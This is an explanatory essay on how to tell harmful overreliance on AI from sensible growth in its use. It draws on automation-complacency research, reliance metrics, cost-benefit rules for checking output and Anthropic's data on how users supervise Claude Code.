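# Telling overreliance on AI from ordinary growth in its use

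## What overreliance means and why growing use is hard to read

Overreliance on AI means relying on an AI system more than its performance on the task warrants. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same problem for decades in autopilots, alarms and other automation. It now also occurs in ordinary office work, where people use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Overreliance is hard to measure because people start to accept more of the output and check less of it both when their reliance is becoming harmful and when they are simply making more use of a useful tool.

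Suppose a software team uses an AI system to write code. One year, its engineers accept 200 of the system's 1,000 proposed changes without reading them, and the next year they accept 400 of 1,000 that way. Their unchecked acceptance, the use of an AI output without examining it, has doubled. Whether this is bad depends on how many of the unread changes were wrong and what the wrong ones could break, and the count doesn't measure either. If one in ten unread changes contained a mistake in both years, unnoticed mistakes rose from 20 to 40. If the system improved so that only one in 25 was wrong in the second year, unnoticed mistakes fell from 20 to 16, and the team also saved reading time.

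The team is invented, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar doubling among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent (an agent can take actions, such as running code, as well as produce text). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking permission at each step in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

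That is plausible, with some reservations. A person who auto-approves the steps may still read the finished code, so auto-approval is not quite the same as unchecked acceptance. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. And an interruption does not always mean the person caught a mistake. Although 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

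### Four causes of rising acceptance

The system may have improved, the engineers may have learned where it is reliable, they may have given it different tasks, or they may have become lax about checking its work. Any of these can increase the number of unread changes from 200 to 400. Suppose all the unread changes in the first year were routine test code, and a tenth of them were wrong.

| Cause | What happens in the second year | Unread mistakes (20 in the first year) |
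|---|---|---|
| The system improved | One unread change in 25 is wrong | 16 |
| The engineers learned where it is reliable | They skip reading only in kinds of work where 3% of changes are wrong | 12 |
| The tasks changed | They request twice as much test code and, as before, leave half of it unread | 40, all in test code |
| Scrutiny lapsed | They stop reading many changes of every kind, a tenth of them wrong | 40, some in code that handles payments |

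Even a count of mistakes would not separate the last two rows. Other records might.

If acceptance rises because the system has improved, other evidence should show the improvement. Colleagues who still read everything would find fewer mistakes, and acceptance would probably jump soon after a new model arrived. Anthropic saw no such jumps in a related measure, the length of Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work. These nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that capability alone did not drive it. This evidence is not conclusive, since users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If staff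 intervened less because the agent had become more reliable, that is recalibration, meaning a change in checking that matches a real change in reliability or in the stakes.

If engineers were learning where the AI is reliable, their acceptance of its work would rise where mistakes are rare and hold steady or fall elsewhere. It would also follow each engineer's own experience more closely than the date. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, uses the term "functional specificity" for trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions instead of the system as a whole. An engineer with this kind of trust accepts unit tests with little checking but still reads every line of a change to the customer database.

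If the tasks changed, the overall acceptance rate would move while the rate within each kind of work stayed the same, a pattern called a mix shift. The mix of tasks can change within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those seven months, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. An overall acceptance rate for April would therefore describe noticeably different work from October's. The group of users also changed, as Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

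If people checked an AI system's work less carefully, they would accept more of it even if the system had not improved. Their reviews would become shorter, and more mistakes would surface late, in testing or in use. People may check less because of habituation, a decline in scrutiny caused by repeated approval without a matching gain in reliability, or because a backlog leaves them no time to read. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written code, considers habituation, backlog and justified trust as possible explanations for the same rise in approvals.

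Several of these causes usually act together, because one leads to another. A better model goes longer without errors, which teaches engineers where it is reliable and encourages them to try harder tasks, but also removes the surprises that keep them reading closely. Harder tasks then reduce checking further. In data from Anthropic's developer interface, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot separate the influences on how long its agent works alone, only observe their combined effect.

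### Reliance, trust and dependence

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or handing it a task. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances prevent it, as when an operator trusts a machine but lacks the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person can also distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. A survey in which the engineers report more trust would therefore not establish that they check less.

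Researchers do not always separate the two. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies have measured both by how often people follow an AI system's predictions.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of overreliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating when delegation is undesirable. One example is a programmer who accepts AI-generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. Such lapses are typically unintentional. Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which people ignore good advice or avoid a system that would have helped them.

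Overdependence is a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgment or practice, whether or not any single output is wrong. It can exist without overreliance. An engineer who has a near-perfect system write every function may never accept a mistake and still lose the ability to write code unaided. Someone who rarely uses AI can also overrely on it once without being dependent on it.

The team's 40% measures only reliance. Experiments commonly measure how often people agree with AI advice, or how often they switch to it after first answering differently. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of both measures, because neither records whether the advice was right. Measuring agreement also counts people as relying on the AI when they would have reached the same answer alone.

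### Misuse, disuse and complacency

Much of this vocabulary predates LLMs. In a 1997 paper on human use of automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. They defined disuse as neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. They used abuse to describe managers and designers automating functions without due regard for the effects on the people left operating the system. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so when a person accepts a bad output, the problem may have started with a manager or designer.

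Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits of the automation. A remedy for misuse can therefore go too far and cause disuse, so a low acceptance figure does not prove that people are relying on a system appropriately.

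Automation complacency is the older name for not watching a machine closely enough when it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the varying one. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures efficiently whether or not reliability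 varied.

That experiment compared steady with varying reliability, so a predictable system may dull the software team's attention even if it isn't especially good. The lapse in attention also depended on people having other work to do at the same time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise ties complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Engineers with a deadline and a queue of AI-written changes are closer to that condition than engineers asked only to review, though half-hour simulator sessions are weak evidence about habits that form over a year.

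Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, report that complacency has no agreed definition and that some researchers dismiss it as a "folk" model, with more common-sense appeal than scientific basis. Under one proposed working definition, a person is complacent when they monitor automation less often than is optimal and performance visibly suffers. This helps, but it assumes an optimal amount of monitoring, which is in dispute.

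Automation bias, a related term, is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that how strong it is and how long it persists appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

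### Why general-purpose systems make the problem harder

An autopilot does a narrow set of related tasks, and investigators can usually establish afterwards whether it did them properly. An LLM may draft a contract, debug a program and advise someone on whether to resign. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that older measures of overreliance fail for LLMs because they assume a single moment of decision and a known right answer. In a long conversation, the system's influence is spread across many turns. One reply can contain both a sound argument and a false citation, and career advice has no known right answer.

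People also want different things from the same tool. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), an online survey, found a robust gap between the accuracy people expect from AI at work and in their personal lives, though it could not identify the cause. An analysis therefore has to separate decision contexts, meaning classes of decisions with similar stakes, reversibility and ease of checking. Otherwise, common cases can hide what happens in the serious ones. In Anthropic's developer-interface data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so an average over all actions would reveal almost nothing about how people supervise irreversible ones.

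Growth in use also makes the record of harm harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The number involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and these cases remained a sustained share of all reported incidents. Wider use would produce more cases even if nobody had become less careful. The sustained share does not show whether overreliance became more common per use, because the database counts reported incidents, not how often people used AI.

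A threshold for unread changes can also go out of date, because the models change every few months. Suppose the team had decided that it could tolerate 30 unread mistakes per 1,000 changes. If a tenth of changes are wrong, somebody should investigate when more than 300 go unread. If a new model halves the error rate, the same tolerance allows 600, and the old threshold flags the team's 400 unnecessarily. If the engineers instead move the system to harder work, where 15% of changes are wrong, 300 unread changes would contain 45 mistakes without prompting an investigation. Models improved fast enough in 2025 and 2026 for a threshold to become wrong in either direction within a year. Success on Anthropic's hardest internal tasks doubled in about four months.

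The question still matters as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to become harder to notice as outputs grow more convincing. A team could then face fewer errors but catch a smaller fraction of them.

### Three views of the excess

Overreliance can be defined in three ways. Under the first definition, people overrely when they accept wrong answers, and rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and follow only the correct advice. Under the second, people overrely only when they check less than the stakes and the error rate justify. Because checking takes effort, a sensible policy will let some mistakes through. Under the third, people overrely when they lose skill and understanding, which can happen gradually even if every output is correct.

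The views differ on how to interpret the team with 400 unread changes. Its falling scrutiny might be evidence of harm, a reasonable saving of effort, or the start of a decline in skill that error counts would not show. They also differ on whether one threshold can serve both test code and payments, and on how to detect a harmful change. Planting mistakes in the output tests whether engineers reject errors, but not whether they could still do the work themselves. The views also give an organisation different reasons for deciding how much productivity to give up for checking.

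## The view that overreliance means accepting wrong answers

Researchers most often judge reliance case by case, counting each acceptance of wrong AI advice as overreliance and each rejection of correct advice as underreliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier research mostly tried to get people to follow more advice, which makes sense only if the advice is perfect. Their example is a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it after getting wrong advice from an AI system. To avoid such errors, people have to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the same standard to lawyers and proposes measuring, for each tool and task, how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

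On this view, if 40 of the software team's 400 unread changes were wrong, the engineers overrelied 40 times, whether or not reading those changes would have revealed the mistakes.

### Measuring whether people can tell the difference

The usual experiment comes from research on how people take advice from each other. A participant, called the judge, answers a question, sees the answer of an advisor, here an AI system, and then answers again. The first answer shows how the person would have answered alone. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of procedure.

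| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers |
| Switch fraction | Answers switched to match the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) |
| Relative AI reliance | Cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right |
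| Relative self-reliance | Cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong |

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves a numerical estimate toward the advice they receive. If someone values a house at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Like the agreement and switch fractions, it doesn't measure whether the advice was any good.

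Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures in the table to fix this. The measures exclude cases where the person's first answer already matched the AI's, since agreement alone does not show reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between someone who gives up a right answer because of the AI and someone who would have been wrong anyway. Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each, but Schemmer and colleagues expect that to remain a theoretical goal.

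The researchers tried the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was right on exactly half. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. When the AI also highlighted the words its advice was based on, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed, at 69%.

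Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but someone who ignored all advice would score 100% on self-reliance. Without explanations, people mostly stuck with their own answers. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the disagreements where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong, which suggests they had little ability to tell right advice from wrong. With explanations, the rates were 39% and 31%, which is weak evidence of some ability to do so. Neither group's final accuracy was significantly better than what people managed alone.

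Researchers still find it useful to separate the cases in this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, found that adding explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But the higher score did not mean people were catching more errors. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

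Studies also differ in what they count as overreliance. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case, while an older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe counts it as overreliance. On multiple-choice questions, a person can also swap one wrong answer for another. For law-school admission questions, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested advice from a language model, counts this swap as overreliance because the advice could not have helped and the person might have learned something by working alone. Readers therefore can't safely compare overreliance rates across studies without checking which cases each rate includes.

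Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported an overreliance rate, ten reported relative AI reliance, nine reported relative self-reliance, and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, and most measured one-off interactions, so they provide little evidence about how experienced users change over months.

### Sixty missed errors or 27

Changes over months can move the measures in opposite directions. Suppose an organisation's staff use an AI system on 1,000 cases a month, and over a year the system improves while the staff catch a smaller share of its errors.

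| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 30 |
| Share of errors that users accept | 60% | 90% |
| Errors that get through | 60 | 27 |
| Errors that users catch | 40 | 3 |

Month 12 looks alarming if the organisation sets its threshold on the share of errors accepted, but it is a clear improvement if the threshold is on the number accepted.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn against equating reliance with decision quality in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI system is right 70% of the time, and people who can't tell its good advice from its bad follow half of it, which gives them an accuracy of 50%. One type of explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, and they are wrong every time they overrule the AI. Accuracy rises to 60% in both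 cases, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would think the two explanations worked equally well.

A threshold meant to limit damage is better based on the number of errors that get through, weighted by the harm each one does. The share of wrong answers accepted is still worth recording because it indicates how well people would cope if the AI got worse. At month 12's level of scrutiny, an error rate of 10% would let 90 errors through, 50% more than in month 1. Fewer errors get through than in month 1 only while the AI's error rate stays below about 6.7%. Harder work or a faulty update could raise the rate above that.

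The comparison also shows that checking now achieves little. If the staff accept every correct output and fix every error they catch, their final accuracy rises from 94% in month 1 to 97.3% in month 12. The AI alone would have scored 90% and then 97%, so the gain from human review falls from four percentage points to 0.3.

The rise to 90% could happen without the staff becoming any less careful. Suppose that 60 of the errors in month 1 were impossible to spot from the information on the screen and 40 were obvious, and that the staff caught all the obvious ones. The developer then fixed most of the obvious errors and some of the hidden ones, leaving three obvious and 27 hidden. If the staff still caught every obvious error, the share they accepted would rise from 60% to 90%. To distinguish this from a real lapse, an organisation would have to compare errors of similar difficulty. It would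 also need to know how many errors got through, which is hard to count because nobody noticed them. Reliance drills, which plant known mistakes in the output, are one way to estimate the number.

### Errors that nobody could have caught

If some errors are impossible to spot, it seems unfair to call people overreliant for accepting them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this objection with two identical loan applications. The AI system advises that both borrowers are unlikely to default, but one repays and the other defaults. By the case-by-case definition, the loan officer relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although nothing distinguished the two applications when the officer decided.

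Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance, and propose strategy-graded reliance in its place. Under their standard, a person relies appropriately if they follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would, and otherwise decide for themselves. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, they have made a good choice even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that a definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

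Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas show why trying to reject some of an AI's advice can lower accuracy. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong in a yes-or-no task, their expected accuracy is A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p), where A is the share of advice they follow and p is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following 70% of its advice at random gives an accuracy of 58%, while following all of it gives 70%. Schemmer and colleagues agree that when none of the AI's errors follow a pattern a person could learn, people should always follow the AI if it is better on average and never follow it if it is worse. They designed their measure for tasks where people can recognise at least some of the AI's errors.

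This objection is convincing as a criticism of how the definition judges people, but the undetectable errors still do harm. The bank loses the same money on the defaulted loan however reasonable the officer was, so it may still want to know how many such loans it is making, even though retraining the officer would not help.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a way to calculate reliance graded by a person's strategy. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, but not the correct answer. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar-looking cases, and picks the answer more likely to be right.

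Suppose a reviewer and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 routine and 50 unusual. The AI is right on 40 of the routine questions and 20 of the unusual ones. The reviewer can see which questions are unusual but has no other way to tell which answers are wrong.

| Way of deciding | AI answers accepted | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal choice: the AI on routine questions, the reviewer on unusual ones | 50 | 70 |
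| Best possible choice while accepting the AI 60 times | 60 | 68 |
| What the reviewer does: accepts the AI on 45 routine and 15 unusual questions | 60 | 64 |

The calculation starts with a baseline, the best score possible from trusting the same source every time. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers and always following the reviewer gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The ideal decision-maker gets 70, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark. Choosing between the two sources case by case can therefore add at most ten correct answers.

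The ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answer in 50% of disagreements, so that is the appropriate level of reliance. The reviewer accepts it in 60% and therefore overrelies. To find out how much this matters, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could get while accepting the AI's answer as often as the reviewer does. That score is 68, two below the ideal decision-maker's. Guo and colleagues call these two lost answers, which are 20% of the available gain of ten, reliance loss. The reviewer actually scores 64. The other four lost answers, or 40% of the available gain, are discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

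This answers most of Fok and Weld's objection. The ideal decision-maker also accepts ten wrong answers from the AI, all on routine questions, and none of them counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues measure lost payoff instead of counting mistakes, so a researcher can give a serious error more weight than a trivial one.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, run by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not detectably improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people overrely. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers too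 often, with or without explanations, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of ones that raise or lower their trust in general.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the discrimination loss. In experiments like this one, nearly every question is unique, so there is no record of how often the AI is right on questions that look the same. For their main estimate, Guo and colleagues treat the collected data as the whole truth, which gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar questions, which lowers the benchmark, and reached the same conclusions. They also admit that a measure to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect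 the other.

If the LSAT result holds more widely, a limit on how often people accept AI output would address the smaller part of the problem. The reviewer in the invented example could gain two correct answers by accepting the AI's answers to ten fewer unusual questions, but would lose six by doing the same with routine ones.

The method also requires knowing what people would have answered alone. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include a step where people answer unaided. An engineer who asks an AI system for a function has not written their own version to compare it with. An organisation could ask some staff to do a sample of cases without AI, but it would have to pay for work that the AI was supposed to save.

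### Why yes-or-no measures fail for language models

Even a sample of unaided work would not settle what counts as following a chatbot's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the model may influence how the user frames the question long before either proposes an answer. In that case, there is no independent first answer from which to calculate a switch fraction.

There may also be no single piece of advice to accept. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user choosing between two options. The model might argue for both and recommend neither. Or it might recommend one, and the user might accept its argument but choose the other. It is unclear whether the user relied on the model.

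When an output is partly correct, the overreliance rate depends on the unit researchers count. Suppose a user keeps a ten-paragraph report in which one paragraph is false. A researcher could count this as one accepted output that was wrong, for an overreliance rate of 100%, or as ten accepted paragraphs, one of them wrong, for a rate of 10%. Accurate passages may also make the false ones harder to question. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

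Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output people keep, for example by comparing the user's draft with the final text sentence by sentence, and following how this changes over a conversation. This measures reliance better than a single yes or no, but it doesn't show whether the reliance was excessive, because someone who keeps every word of a report gets the same score whether the report is correct or false.

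Researchers can still apply the case-by-case definition to some work by splitting the output into parts that have right answers. They can check each citation in a legal brief or each function in a program, but they can't do this for advice on whether to end a relationship. Raees and Papangelis found that research had mostly studied tasks with fixed right answers and had barely explored measures for generative AI.

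### Judging outcomes instead of outputs

For tasks without a right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by the user's outcome. Users would be relying appropriately if they relied on the model and achieved the outcome they wanted, and overrelying if they relied on it and didn't. They would be underrelying if they failed without the model when they could have succeeded only by relying on it. Researchers could check factual tasks immediately, but might have to wait days or weeks to learn how someone's plan or personal decision turned out.

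The proposal has advantages. It applies to open-ended tasks, and it doesn't count a user as overreliant for receiving a false citation and deleting it. It also draws attention to what people wanted from the tool, which in a personal matter may be their own well-being more than an accurate answer.

When used to label individual decisions, though, these definitions make the problem of luck worse. Someone who takes a job on sensible advice from a chatbot and loses it when the company fails would count as overreliant. An engineer who ships code without reading it would count as relying appropriately until the code breaks. The definitions are also lopsided, because underreliance requires that relying on the model would have led to a better outcome, but overreliance doesn't require that the user would have done better without it. A patient who follows good advice about an incurable illness and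 doesn't recover would therefore count as overreliant.

Adding that requirement would fix the definition but make it harder to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the model. Researchers can estimate the difference for groups. If they randomly assigned similar people to work with or without an AI system, differences due to luck would largely average out, and a worse average outcome among the people with AI would be good evidence of harm. The comparison could not show which decisions went wrong, and if the effects of advice took months to appear, the model might have changed by then.

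## The view that less checking can be a sensible response

Judging people by the errors they accept, or by how things turn out for them, ignores the time it takes to check an AI system's output, which they could spend on other work. At some point, the mistakes another check would catch no longer justify the time it takes. On this view, people overrely only if they stop checking before that point. When a system improves, checking less can be the right response.

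### A missed fault does not prove complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call operators complacent. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy requires. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their objection that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

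Suppose a warning light stays on for 30 seconds, and an operator's other work lets them glance at it once a minute at most. They will miss half the warnings without doing anything wrong. If they glance at it only every two minutes, they will miss three-quarters, and only the extra quarter is due to complacency. An investigator who counts missed warnings can't tell how many were due to complacency without knowing how often the operator looked and how often they should have.

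In 2003, Moray distinguished complacent operators, who check too rarely, from sceptical ones, who check too often and neglect other work. He called monitoring at the best rate "eutactic". An operator who checks at the best rate, or even too often, can still miss a fault.

This is a fair criticism of the 1993 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked for them. People whose automation varied in reliability caught more, so catching more was possible. But the experiment doesn't establish that catching more was worth the attention it took from steering and managing fuel.

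Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to work out the best strategy. They modelled a similar flight simulation, in which people had several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for their monitoring than the others, which fits the older finding that they did worse. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with the conclusion that complacency caused the poor performance, since people who were growing complacent should have moved further from the best strategy.

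The result makes complacency a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. People may have trusted the automation too much from the start and corrected this only partly. They may also have become more efficient because they had practised the other tasks and had more attention to spare. The conclusion also depends on the penalties assumed in the model, because a higher penalty for a missed fault would make the same glances look less efficient.

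### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for checking AI output. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the person pays c and still suffers the loss when the check fails to catch an error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

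p × d × L > c

Checking saves money when the error rate is above c ÷ (d × L), where c is the cost of a check, d is the share of errors it catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. If a check costs $10 of someone's time and catches 70% of errors, the break-even error rate is $10 ÷ (0.7 × L), or about $14.29 ÷ L.

| Loss from an error | Break-even error rate | Expected saving per check when 5% of outputs are wrong | Expected saving per check when 1% are wrong |
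|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 14% | $3.50 | $0.70 |
| $1,000 | 1.4% | $35 | $7 |
| $50,000 | 0.03% | $1,750 | $350 |

If a $10 check catches 70% of errors and a new model reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%, people whose mistakes cost $1,000 should stop checking, because each check now saves only $7 on average. People whose mistakes cost $50,000 should keep checking, because each check still saves $350. If both groups stopped, their usage records would show the same fall in scrutiny, though stopping would be sensible for the first group and harmful for the second. The error rate at which a check saves exactly what it costs is 50 times higher for the first group, so a single threshold for the share of unchecked outputs would be badly wrong for at least one group.

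Checking the software team's test code may never have been worthwhile. Suppose the engineers leave 400 changes to test code unread, 40 of them are wrong, and each mistake costs $100 to fix later. Reading all 400 would cost $4,000 and catch 28 mistakes, which would save $2,800. By the break-even rule, the engineers were right to leave all 400 changes unread, even though they overrelied 40 times under the case-by-case definition.

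The rule also explains why it can be sensible to check some kinds of output and not others. An average error rate of 1% might come from routine work, which makes up 90% of cases and is wrong 0.5% of the time, and unusual cases, which make up the other 10% and are wrong 5.5% of the time. If each mistake costs $1,000, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1.4%, so people should stop checking the routine work and keep checking the unusual cases. It would be a mistake to stop all checking because the average had fallen below 1.4%.

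People can usually estimate what a check costs, but the calculation also depends on how often the system is wrong and how many errors they miss, and they may have little idea of either. A loss of $50,000 may also ruin a small firm, so the firm could reasonably pay more for checks than they save on average. The rule also assumes there is time for every worthwhile check, but a team with a backlog has to choose among them.

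### Why the best strategy may not depend on reliability

Under the break-even rule, a sufficiently reliable system no longer needs checking. But in Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The two probably differ because operators of a live system choose how often to look for faults that are visible only briefly, while someone reviewing a document can look at it at any time.

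A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose faults that the automation misses occur at an average rate of r per second, and each stays visible for W seconds. The operator looks every T seconds, each look costs k, and each missed fault costs L. A look always reveals a fault that is visible at the time. If T is longer than W, the operator catches a share W ÷ T of the faults, and the average cost per second is

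k ÷ T + r × L × (1 − W ÷ T)

which can be rearranged as

r × L + (k − r × W × L) ÷ T

If r × W × L is greater than k, looking more often always reduces the cost until T equals W, when the operator catches every fault and gains nothing by looking more often still. If r × W × L is less than k, the operator does best never to look. No level of reliability makes it best to look at a rate in between. Since r × W is the chance that a look finds a fault, the condition for looking is the break-even rule again, with checks that never fail.

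Suppose a fault is visible for ten seconds, and an operator loses one point for each look and 500 for each missed fault. If the automation misses a fault every 200 seconds on average, a look prevents an expected loss of 25 points. If it misses one every 1,000 seconds, a look prevents an expected loss of five. The operator should look every ten seconds in both cases, although one system is five times as reliable as the other. They should stop only if the automation misses faults less than once every 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, far longer than the half-hour sessions in the 1993 experiment.

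Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum may similarly have stayed the same because missed faults were serious enough to justify the same monitoring at every level of reliability they considered. For the $50,000 decisions in the table, too, people should check every output whether 5% or 1% are wrong. Better reliability justifies less checking only if it brings the error rate below break-even, so a team can't defend checking less just by pointing out that the model has improved.

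### Experienced users who approve more and interrupt more

Real users rarely calculate any of this, but they may learn to behave as if they had. The best-known evidence that they do is Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent. Experienced users auto-approved about twice the share of sessions that new users did, but they also interrupted the agent almost twice as often.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in oversight strategy, since people who approve each action beforehand rarely need to interrupt. It holds that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

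The break-even rule partly supports this. Most single steps in a coding session are easy to undo, so a bad one does little harm and approving each one is a poor use of time. A bad plan, however, can waste all the steps that follow it. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, and that each user message set off about ten actions on average. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they have found a mistake, but these figures suggest that they pay more attention to plans than to single actions.

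The agent's own questions could also justify less checking. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. If it asks mainly when it is likely to go wrong, the steps it takes without asking are safer than average, and people can reasonably check fewer of them. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, in which case the absence of a question would not be a good reason to check less.

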